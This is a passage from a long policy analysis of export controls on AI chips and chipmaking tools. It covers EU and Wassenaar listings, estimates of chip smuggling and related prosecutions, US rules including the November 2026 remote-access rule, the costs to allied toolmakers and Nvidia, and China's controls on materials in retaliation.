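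This is some of the best public evidence that AI chips reached the Wassenaar Arrangement. In October 2023, BIS promised to submit its chip controls to the Arrangement. By May 2025, EU countries had accepted a control on such chips, apparently based on an American text, and said they had made their commitments as Wassenaar members. The simplest explanation is that the United States submitted a proposal, the experts or a group of governments raised the threshold, and the Plenary never adopted the proposal. Finland had already used the figure of 6,000 in its national decree. It is not known whether Russia alone stopped the proposal.

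In practice, the European entry on AI chips matters less than the one on lithography. Europe has no large maker of AI chips, and most of the world's supply goes from Asian factories to buyers without entering the Union. The chip entry applies to chips that leave the Union or pass through it, and to sales abroad that brokers in the Union arrange. It therefore mainly affects resale, and American law already covers the resale of Nvidia's chips.

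### The second round, in force since November 2026

The Commission announced the next update on 14 September 2026, and Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November. Like the 2025 update, it combined the regimes' decisions from the previous year with what The Brussels Times describes as additional commitments that member states had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Many of the new entries concern chipmaking. The Commission had listed EUV masks and the pellicles that protect them in 2025, and it now added equipment for making and inspecting the masks. According to *Check your material master*, a briefing by AEB, a German company that sells export control software, the additions also include machines that clean wafers one at a time and machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals that chipmakers use for very fine wiring. Other new entries cover semiconductor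 power switches, sensors that measure rotation, and technology for the compressors in gas turbines.

The update also added more chips and electronic assemblies for advanced computing. The Commission describes the chips as having one or more "digital processing units", the same wording that opens the 2025 entry. The published summaries give no performance figures, so the update may have lowered a limit, added another test, such as one for density, or made some other change. The table compares the American limits with the 2025 list, and the new version may have narrowed the gap.

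Japan began controlling wafer-cleaning machines and equipment for inspecting EUV masks in July 2023, and the United States did so that October. The EU added these kinds of equipment to its common list three years later. The Commission can update the list quickly by delegated act once member states have made their commitments, but they first have to agree on what to commit to, and the Commission has added new items only once a year.

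### Licences are still a national decision

*EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, an article from the Dutch industry body Holland High Tech, argues that deciding on a common list in Brussels would keep member states from facing foreign pressure alone. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the step vital for the economic security of European companies.

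The common list has offered limited protection so far because it determines only which items need a licence. National officials still decide whether to grant one, and the MATCH Act is mainly about those decisions. Washington wants the Netherlands to refuse sales of machines that are already on a European list, so longer lists do not help with that dispute. Šefčovič and five other governments publicly supported the Dutch in November 2026, but this support came from ordinary diplomacy among ministers and did not depend on the new entries.

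Countries with similar control lists can still make different licensing decisions. The H200 exceeds both the American and the European limits. Under the US rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), a company that wants to sell it to China must show, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. A European official has no reason to protect those orders, and could refuse a sale that BIS would allow or allow one that BIS would refuse.

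National lists remain, although Hogan Lovells expected governments to repeal the parts that overlapped with the common list. The Commission has issued a non-binding Recommendation on coordinating these lists, which was one of the White Paper's main proposals. Portugal Global's *Economic security with new recommendation on export controls* describes the Recommendation as a framework to help member states align their lists.

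### The Commission's power and the review of the regulation

The legislators gave the Commission a five-year power to amend the list, starting on 9 September 2021. The regulation required the Commission to report on its use of the power at least nine months before that period ended, which meant by 9 December 2025. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late.

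The report covers seven delegated acts. Six updated the control list, and one removed Russia from the destinations to which companies could ship certain items under a general authorisation. The Commission concluded that there was "a clear need" for a tacit extension of five years, under which its power to adopt such acts continues unless Parliament or the Council objects. Clauses of this kind usually set the deadline for objections three months before the period ends. That would have been 9 June, so the report probably came too late for Parliament or the Council to act on it.

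It would have told the legislators little about the most disputable use of the power. The Commission wrote that it had kept the list in line with the regimes' decisions and with commitments that member states had made, as Wassenaar members, "to control additional items uniformly". It did not mention that Wassenaar had never adopted those items, although it had said so in the 2025 memorandum.

A wider review of the regulation is under way. The White Paper proposed bringing it forward to the first quarter of 2025, but the public consultation did not open until 23 July 2026 and closed on 15 October, within the period the regulation originally set. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* lists the regulation's aims, including preventing dangerous exports and reducing paperwork for companies. The Commission must report its findings to Parliament and the Council.

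The review gives legislators a chance to settle the meaning of Article 17. They could amend the regulation to say that a commitment among some of a regime's members is enough, how many members must make it, and whether any must come from outside the Union. They could also give the Union the power to list items on its own judgment, an idea the Commission raised in 2024. The Union would then no longer need to describe such controls as Wassenaar commitments, but member states would first have to accept that it could restrict their companies' exports without a prior commitment from each of them.

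## Enforcement without a common regime

Control lists, including the Wassenaar Arrangement's and the European Union's new one, have no effect unless national officials enforce them. Members of the Arrangement agree to control the same items and tell each other about some of their licensing decisions, but the Arrangement has no inspectors, no court and no power to impose fines. The United States and its allies therefore gave up very little enforcement when they began to adopt controls outside it.

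### What Wassenaar members report to each other

Wassenaar members report only on sales to countries outside the arrangement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), they report every six months on both weapons and dual-use goods. For most dual-use items, they report only refused licences, and only as totals. For items on the sensitive part of the list, they report each refusal separately, normally within 60 days, and also give totals for approved sales.

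According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, reports of refused export licenses alert members to sales that might undermine its aims. For example, if German officials refuse to license the sale of a sensitive laser to a trading company in Dubai, French officials know to be careful when the same company approaches a supplier in Lyon.

Reports of refused licences would have done little against chip smuggling, because smugglers do not usually apply for licences. Members also had no duty to report on AI chips, because the Wassenaar Arrangement never listed them. Members could have shared information voluntarily, but Russia would have received it too.

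The lack of a Wassenaar entry for AI chips probably mattered more in countries that copy the Wassenaar lists without being members, such as Singapore. In early 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, rather than with breaking an export control, over servers worth $390 million, which news reports linked to Nvidia chips. A Wassenaar entry would probably have led Singapore to adopt its own control, which its customs officers could have enforced directly.

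The new arrangements replace only part of Wassenaar's information exchange. License Exception IEC does not require governments to share information about refusals. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation is stricter than Wassenaar on refusals. A government that wants to approve a sale must first consult any member state that has refused an essentially identical one, and must explain itself if it goes ahead. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agreed in June 2023 to coordinate export enforcement, mainly against Russian buyers. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a network for protecting sensitive technology in April 2024. Neither group includes the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based.

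### How many AI chips reached China illegally

Three groups have estimated the number of smuggled chips, which nobody has counted. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, covers 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extends that estimate through 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, is the most detailed.

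The table uses figures from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
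| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI calculated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting those that left the legal supply chain and by counting those sold in China. The two counts should roughly match, because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

For the first calculation, the researchers added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each was likely to sell in a year, based mostly on interviews by journalists, and got about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

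The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators discover. If they find 80 per cent, 100,000 known smuggled chips imply a total of 125,000, but if they find only 10 per cent, the total is a million. Epoch AI assumed a rate of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gave the range inconsistently, as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

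Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the 282,000. One is an alleged scheme to divert servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

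The three estimates are also not fully independent, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about Chinese dealers from CNAS.

Researchers working from official records have found much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and said its findings almost certainly understated the total.

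Trade statistics suggest a larger flow of smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. But countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, so servers that travelled legally through a third country could explain part of the gap.

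The evidence for a total in the hundreds of thousands is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3 per cent of the world's. The controls still made these chips more expensive, as Epoch AI reports that they could resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. None of the three estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal.

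### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

In the largest American case, which concerns Super Micro servers, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that Liaw and Sun were arrested and that Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, remained a fugitive.

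Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, and the company has cut ties with all three men.

How much of the $2.5 billion ended up in China is still uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when servers worth $510 million reached the country, and otherwise states that most of the servers one company ordered went there.

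The case also shows how hard it is to check on chips after a sale, even with in-person inspections, which are among the strongest checks an export agency has. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, and more than two years later, in December 2025, Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China.

Other American cases are much smaller. Epoch AI lists one involving about 1,600 H100s and another involving 400 A100s. In a third, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. The Justice Department announced those pleas on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The timing probably did not help officials persuade other governments to treat such sales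 as a serious offence, although it did not excuse the earlier exports.

BIS, the agency responsible for the controls, has a small budget compared with the trade it polices. In June 2025, CNAS put that budget at $191 million a year, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. About $55 million of it went on enforcement, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though BIS had taken on the controls against Russia and the chip rules since 2022. The White House had asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for 2026.

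CNAS suggested ways to find diverted chips without hiring many more inspectors. BIS could require sellers to notify it when a controlled chip changes hands, and chip designers could add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. CNAS also proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the fines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar programme for financial fraud. CNAS calculated that it had helped to collect at least $7 billion since 2011.

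### Chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools are much harder to smuggle than chips. A lithography machine is enormous, only a few companies can make one, and it needs regular maintenance from the manufacturer's staff. Most of what China has gained from weak tool controls has therefore come through legal sales.

Those sales grew quickly after the first controls. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, reported that China spent $28.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $49.6 billion in 2024. In October 2025 the US House select committee on China calculated that five leading toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China accounted for 39 per cent of their revenue.

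These totals show that the controls had not reduced China's overall access to foreign tools by 2024. They are not evidence that companies broke the law, because much of the equipment was for older types of chips that no country had tried to stop China from making, and Chinese companies were also buying early because they expected tighter rules.

Differences between the allies' rules explain some of the sales. The committee found that Japanese and Dutch companies had sold to Chinese manufacturers that American companies could not supply. This was usually legal, because neither Japan nor the Netherlands has an equivalent of the American Entity List for chipmakers. The countries' lists of controlled tools also differed for long periods, as with wafer-cleaning machines between 2023 and 2025.

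The United States has imposed the largest known penalties for illegal sales. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million, at a time when Washington was also trying to protect the company from foreign competition. In July 2025 Cadence, an American supplier of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to the National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had blacklisted in 2015.

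Allied courts punish illegal transfers of chip technology. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing information to Russia. However, the charge came under sanctions law, and the case did not involve the Dutch controls on tools that might go to China.

The small number of Dutch penalties is weak evidence of poor enforcement. Dutch officials expected about 20 licence applications a year under their first list of tools, compared with some 1,700 additional applications for BIS under its October 2022 rule, so they can examine each sale closely before it happens. A licensing office that deals with a handful of manufacturers can prevent more violations, so it has fewer to punish.

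Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States has to rally its partners to keep China from getting tools it needs for its military ambitions. That would mostly mean persuading allied governments to refuse sales they now allow.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

AI chips pose a different problem because they can pass through almost any country. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to deal with this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule then treated countries in three broad ways:

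- The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal.
- Most other countries could import a limited amount of computing power, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with extra allowances for small orders and approved companies.

A buyer in the middle tier could order about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for approval to build data centres more freely, provided they kept most of their computing power in that tier.

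Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement had little bearing on a country's tier. Of the 42 members, 18 were in the top tier, including the United States, and 23 were in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India. Russia was in the bottom tier. Taiwan, which has never been a member, was in the top tier because of its part in making the chips.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May, after companies and foreign governments protested, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

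The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Advanced AI chips still formally needed a licence for every destination, but BIS enforced the requirement only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. Exporters had to rely on official guidance to know which parts of the law applied.

### The United Arab Emirates as a favoured destination

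The Trump administration replaced the tiers with bilateral deals. In May 2025 it made a technology agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where developers were planning some of the world's largest data centres. Under the old rules, BIS required chip licences for a group of countries that included the UAE, partly because of concern about missile technology.

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into Country Group A:5, the group of close partners that includes South Korea. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* shows no UAE membership in any of the four multilateral regimes. BIS justified the move by citing the country's export controls, its military help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States.

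Under the new status, BIS kept the licence requirement for chip sales to the UAE but exempted government agencies, a list of approved companies, and certain American AI companies and their local subsidiaries. Other companies can ask BIS to approve them, and it will consider their past compliance with export rules.

Two AI companies based in the UAE are on the approved list, on the condition that they become American companies by 6 April 2027. If they do not, they must apply again to keep their status. A company can have good security without becoming American, so the requirement suggests that Washington wants control over the companies that own large amounts of computing power, in addition to keeping chips out of China.

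The approach has some enforcement advantages over a general agreement between governments. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and it can withdraw a company's approval without penalising the whole country. But the terms depend on what Washington wants from each partner, so other countries cannot easily tell what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

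Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an Nvidia chip could generally rent access to one in another country. BIS had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS had begun to restrict remote use in its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register, Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 must screen their customers so that blacklisted organisations cannot use the chips remotely. The policy also caps sales of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Neither condition addressed data centres in other countries that rented chips to Chinese companies.

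The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule does not treat renting computing power as an export. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

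Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence is required if the combined total processing performance of the chips involved exceeds 12 million. One H200 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants to rent H200s to a Chinese AI developer. With 700 chips, their combined total processing performance is about 11.1 million and the new control does not apply. With 800, it is about 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence, even if the chips are split between two linked data centres. The rule would exempt an online retailer that used the chips only to recommend products to its customers.

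The control also covers a later change of use. An operator that buys chips for local customers and then offers them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no such plan at the time of purchase. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future American chips.

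This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a practical threat against operators who need to keep buying newer processors. The threat works less well against an operator that already has all the chips it wants. BIS also still has to discover who is using the chips, and remote use involves no shipment to the customer that an inspector could look for. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS tells data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, so private companies will do much of the checking.

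The second part of the rule covers physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these five countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and none of them belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries of American parents are exempt from this requirement. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption depends on monthly reports. A data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence if it belongs to an American cloud company, but not if it belongs to a Malaysian or Japanese competitor. The exemption does not cover the remote-access control, so the American company would still need a licence to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese developer.

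A company's nationality is a rough measure of diversion risk. BIS can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, and large cloud providers have strong reasons to protect their access to chips. But Super Micro's headquarters in California did not prevent the alleged diversion.

The rule also tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for other companies. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips unless the factory can show otherwise, and the new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that face a licence requirement. The problem was already known, and CNAS noted that in 2025 US officials were investigating TSMC for its role in making chips for Huawei.

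BIS also warned foreign governments that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. It could put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no comparable penalty for members that enforce controls poorly or for countries that never joined.

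These threats are broad and may be hard to carry out. American companies have large investments in Singapore and Malaysia, so import restrictions would hurt them too. Malaysia has also cooperated. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that the Malaysian government planned tighter rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. It was still one of the five countries in the November rule, which gives other governments a reason to doubt that cooperation will spare them.

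The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the rule, but it has not explained the wording. It will still have to process the licences. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or the list of countries.

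### Which kind of enforcement does most of the work?

Governments control exports of lithography machines mainly through national licensing. Dutch officials have blocked ASML's sales of EUV machines to China by not licensing them. Washington pressed for that policy, but it does not have to find the machines at a border, because the Dutch government knows the manufacturer and can stop a sale before the machine leaves the country. Japan is in a similar position with Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

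The same system is much less effective at reducing China's total purchases, because allied officials cannot block sales of unlisted equipment and may approve sales of listed equipment. Better inspections would not change this. The United States controls some of the remaining sales through the foreign direct product rule, but it exempts most of the countries with important toolmakers.

Controls on AI chips depend mainly on US law, which covers Nvidia's and AMD's processors wherever TSMC makes them. European and Japanese licensing adds little, since few of the chips pass through Europe or Japan on their way to China. Without US controls, the allies' combined control lists would not keep most of these chips from Chinese buyers.

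U.S. enforcement is much weaker once the chips are in a third country. BIS can declare that its law applies to a server in Malaysia, but it cannot search the building without permission or arrest the owner. It depends on local police, information from suppliers and the fear of losing access to future chips. In the Super Micro case, investigators arrested the two defendants who were in the United States, but not the one who worked in Taiwan.

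Cooperation from countries such as Malaysia and Singapore therefore matters more for chips than cooperation from the allies that negotiated over chipmaking tools. Washington has sought it through separate demands, favours and threats, without offering these governments common rules or a say in writing them. A Wassenaar entry for AI chips might have given customs officers in several of these countries a domestic law to enforce, though it would not have provided more inspectors. For now, the United States has to persuade each government to enforce an American rule, and its export agency's entire budget in 2025 was less than the price of 10,000 smuggled servers.

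## Who bears the cost among allies

Export controls cost companies sales. How that cost is divided among allied countries depends on which of them can make the product and whether all of them stop selling it.

### A worked example of backfilling

A hypothetical Chinese factory wants 100 etching machines at $10 million each and would normally buy 60 from an American company and 40 from a Japanese competitor. If the United States alone bans such sales, and the Japanese company can build enough machines, the factory buys all 100 from the Japanese company. It makes as many chips as before, but the American company loses $600 million of sales to its competitor.

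If both governments ban the sale, the factory gets no machines, and the companies lose $600 million and $400 million in sales. Assume each government would give up $700 million of its own company's sales to keep all 100 machines out of China. The table adds that value to each country's change in sales, in millions of dollars.

| | Japan allows sales | Japan bans sales |
|---|---|---|
| United States allows sales | US 0, Japan 0 | US +400, Japan −400 |
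| United States bans sales | US −600, Japan +600 | US +100, Japan +300 |

The United States and Japan face a prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if both ban the sale than if neither does, but once the United States has banned it, Japan gains $600 million by staying out and only $300 million by joining. The United States would have the same incentive to stay out if Japan went first, so each government prefers to wait for the other.

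An American ban alone would have some effect if the Japanese company were short of capacity. If the company could build only 70 machines a year, the factory would go without 30 until the company expanded. Congress has worried about foreign suppliers for decades. By 1969, according to Casey, it required the president to consider whether buyers could get a product elsewhere before controlling its export.

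The example fits etching and deposition, where Lam Research and Applied Materials compete with Tokyo Electron. It does not fit advanced lithography, because no American company can take a sale that ASML gives up, or AI chips, because Nvidia's main rival for Chinese customers is Huawei, a Chinese company. The Netherlands therefore bears most of the cost of lithography controls, the United States most of the cost of chip controls, and South Korea most of the cost of controls on high-bandwidth memory.

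### China's share of toolmakers' sales

The table gives China's share of sales, in per cent, from the companies' annual figures. Financial years end in June at Lam and KLA and in October at Applied. The ASML figures cover machines but not servicing.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14 | 29 | 41 | 33 |
| Applied Materials | 28 | 27 | 37 | 30 |
| Lam Research | 31 | 26 | 42 | 34 |
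| KLA | 29 | 27 | 43 | 33 |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from roughly a quarter to 44 per cent in the financial year that ended in March 2024. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) gives the 44 per cent figure.

China's share of sales has fallen further in 2026. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). At Applied, China's share was 28 per cent in the quarter to July, down from 35 per cent a year earlier.

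These falls do not necessarily mean that the companies sold much less to China. Applied Materials' sales to China that quarter were $2.51 billion, against $2.55 billion a year earlier (*Form 8-K*, 2026). China's share fell almost entirely because the company's total revenue rose 25 per cent, as AI companies' demand for chips led factories elsewhere to buy more equipment.

### Controls and stockpiling

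The controls reduced some sales immediately. In late 2022 Lam told investors to expect to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023, and KLA estimated it would lose $600 million to $900 million. China's share of sales fell slightly at all three American toolmakers, Lam, KLA and Applied Materials, in their 2023 financial years. Even so, Applied Materials increased its total sales of chipmaking systems from $18.8 billion to $19.7 billion.

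Chinese orders then surged. At Applied Materials, China's share of sales peaked at 45 per cent in the quarter to January 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat*. That quarter began just after BIS had tightened its rules, and fear of further controls was one reason for the surge. China was also building many factories for older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly did not cover. Memory manufacturers elsewhere had cut their spending, which raised China's share of the total, and ASML was filling old Chinese orders that it had previously been too busy to meet.

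After the Dutch restricted ASML's newer immersion machines, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the five leading toolmakers by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which the Dutch did not control until September 2024, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 70 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

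HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026) cites estimates that Chinese companies have accumulated more than 300 DUV machines. It does not explain who made the estimates or how many of the machines are in use, so the figure is poor evidence of how long the stockpile would last.

If Chinese companies bought equipment early, some of the later fall in sales is due to stockpiling and is not a new loss. Averaging over several years helps to correct for this. From 2022 to 2025, China accounted for an average of 33 per cent of Lam's revenue and 30.5 per cent of Applied Materials', both slightly above their 2022 levels. Applied's sales to China were about $7.3 billion in its 2022 financial year, $10.1 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in 2025. The controls may well have kept both companies from growing faster in China, but by 2025 they had not reduced Applied's sales there below the 2022 level.

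The toolmakers also replaced the sales they lost after the peak. Applied's sales to China fell by $1.6 billion in 2025, while its sales to Taiwan rose by $2.8 billion and its total revenue by $1.2 billion. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had predicted that if China could not build factories, other countries would build them instead, perhaps after "a temporary hiccup".

Tokyo Electron cut its profit forecast for the year to March 2026, partly because of slower Chinese sales, according to Chiang and Hsiao's *Tokyo Electron revises profit outlook amid China sales slowdown and market shifts*. TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) reports that the company's finance director expected tools for advanced chips to make up for the decline. They narrowly did, and revenue rose by 0.5 per cent to a record ¥2.44 trillion,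 according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026).

Since then the AI boom has made the Chinese market matter less to all of them. ASML's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Applied's revenue rose by 53 per cent in the quarter to October (Morningstar, *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand*, 2026). Companies that cannot build machines fast enough to meet demand lose little by refusing a customer, but they will lose more if AI spending slows.

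### Nvidia's losses

Nvidia has lost more from the controls than any toolmaker. After Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. It also reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next. These actual and expected lost sales total $10.5 billion over six months, more than Applied Materials sold to China in its entire 2025 financial year.

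China's share of Nvidia's revenue had already fallen from 21 per cent in the year to January 2023 to 13 per cent two years later. As at Applied, much of that fall came from faster growth elsewhere. Nvidia's sales to China roughly tripled over the same period, to about $17 billion, so the H20 ban interrupted a growing business.

### Market value and research

Company accounts cannot show how a supplier would have done without the controls. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this. They identified Chinese companies that the United States had put under export controls and used supply-chain data to find their American suppliers. They compared each supplier's share price after the announcement with the price expected from general market movements.

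Within about 20 days, the suppliers' shares had fallen by 2.5 per cent relative to that prediction. The losses averaged $857 million per company and totalled about $130 billion. Affected suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not under controls, and their bank lending, profits and employment fell. The economists found no sign that the suppliers had replaced lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

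The study covers export controls on many industries, not just chips, and a fall in share prices measures what investors expect to lose. It also predates most of the AI boom. Applied's growth in Taiwan suggests that toolmakers have found new customers more easily than the average supplier did.

Chip companies fund research from revenue, so lost sales today could mean worse products later. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group forecast that a complete ban on chip sales to China would reduce American chip companies' revenue by 37 per cent and their world market share by 18 percentage points. The United States never imposed a complete ban, so the forecast remains untested.

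The effect on toolmakers looks small so far. In late 2025, Applied Materials expected new American controls to reduce its 2026 revenue by about $600 million, according to Particle.news' *Applied Materials Beats Q4, Lifts Outlook as China Curbs Darken 2026*. The company spends about 13 per cent of its revenue on research and development, so that loss would correspond to about $76 million of research. But it raised its research and development spending by $400 million, to $3.1 billion, over the first nine months of its 2026 financial year.

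### China's retaliation

China has restricted materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch published their lithography rule and three weeks before the Japanese rule took effect, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Manufacturers use gallium in power and radio chips, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses. China produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. The licence requirement applied to every destination, but the largest buyers of Chinese gallium products in 2022 had been Japan, Germany and the Netherlands.

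On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS published its new tool rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also forbade anyone in a third country to pass them on to American buyers, so a Japanese or German trader could break Chinese law by selling to an American customer. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions on the U.S. Economy* (2024), Nedal Nassar and colleagues at the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, a small loss for the whole economy but a serious one for the few industries involved.

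Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, gave Beijing more leverage. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven of them to any country, in response to American tariffs rather than chip controls. Suzuki temporarily stopped making its Swift car in Japan, and several European suppliers of car parts closed production lines, although their governments were not parties to the dispute.

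That October, ten days after BIS introduced the affiliates rule, China announced that it would also require licences for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The plan closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. Exports for use in making advanced chips would have faced case-by-case review. Beijing suspended the plan in November under the same truce that led Washington to suspend the affiliates rule.

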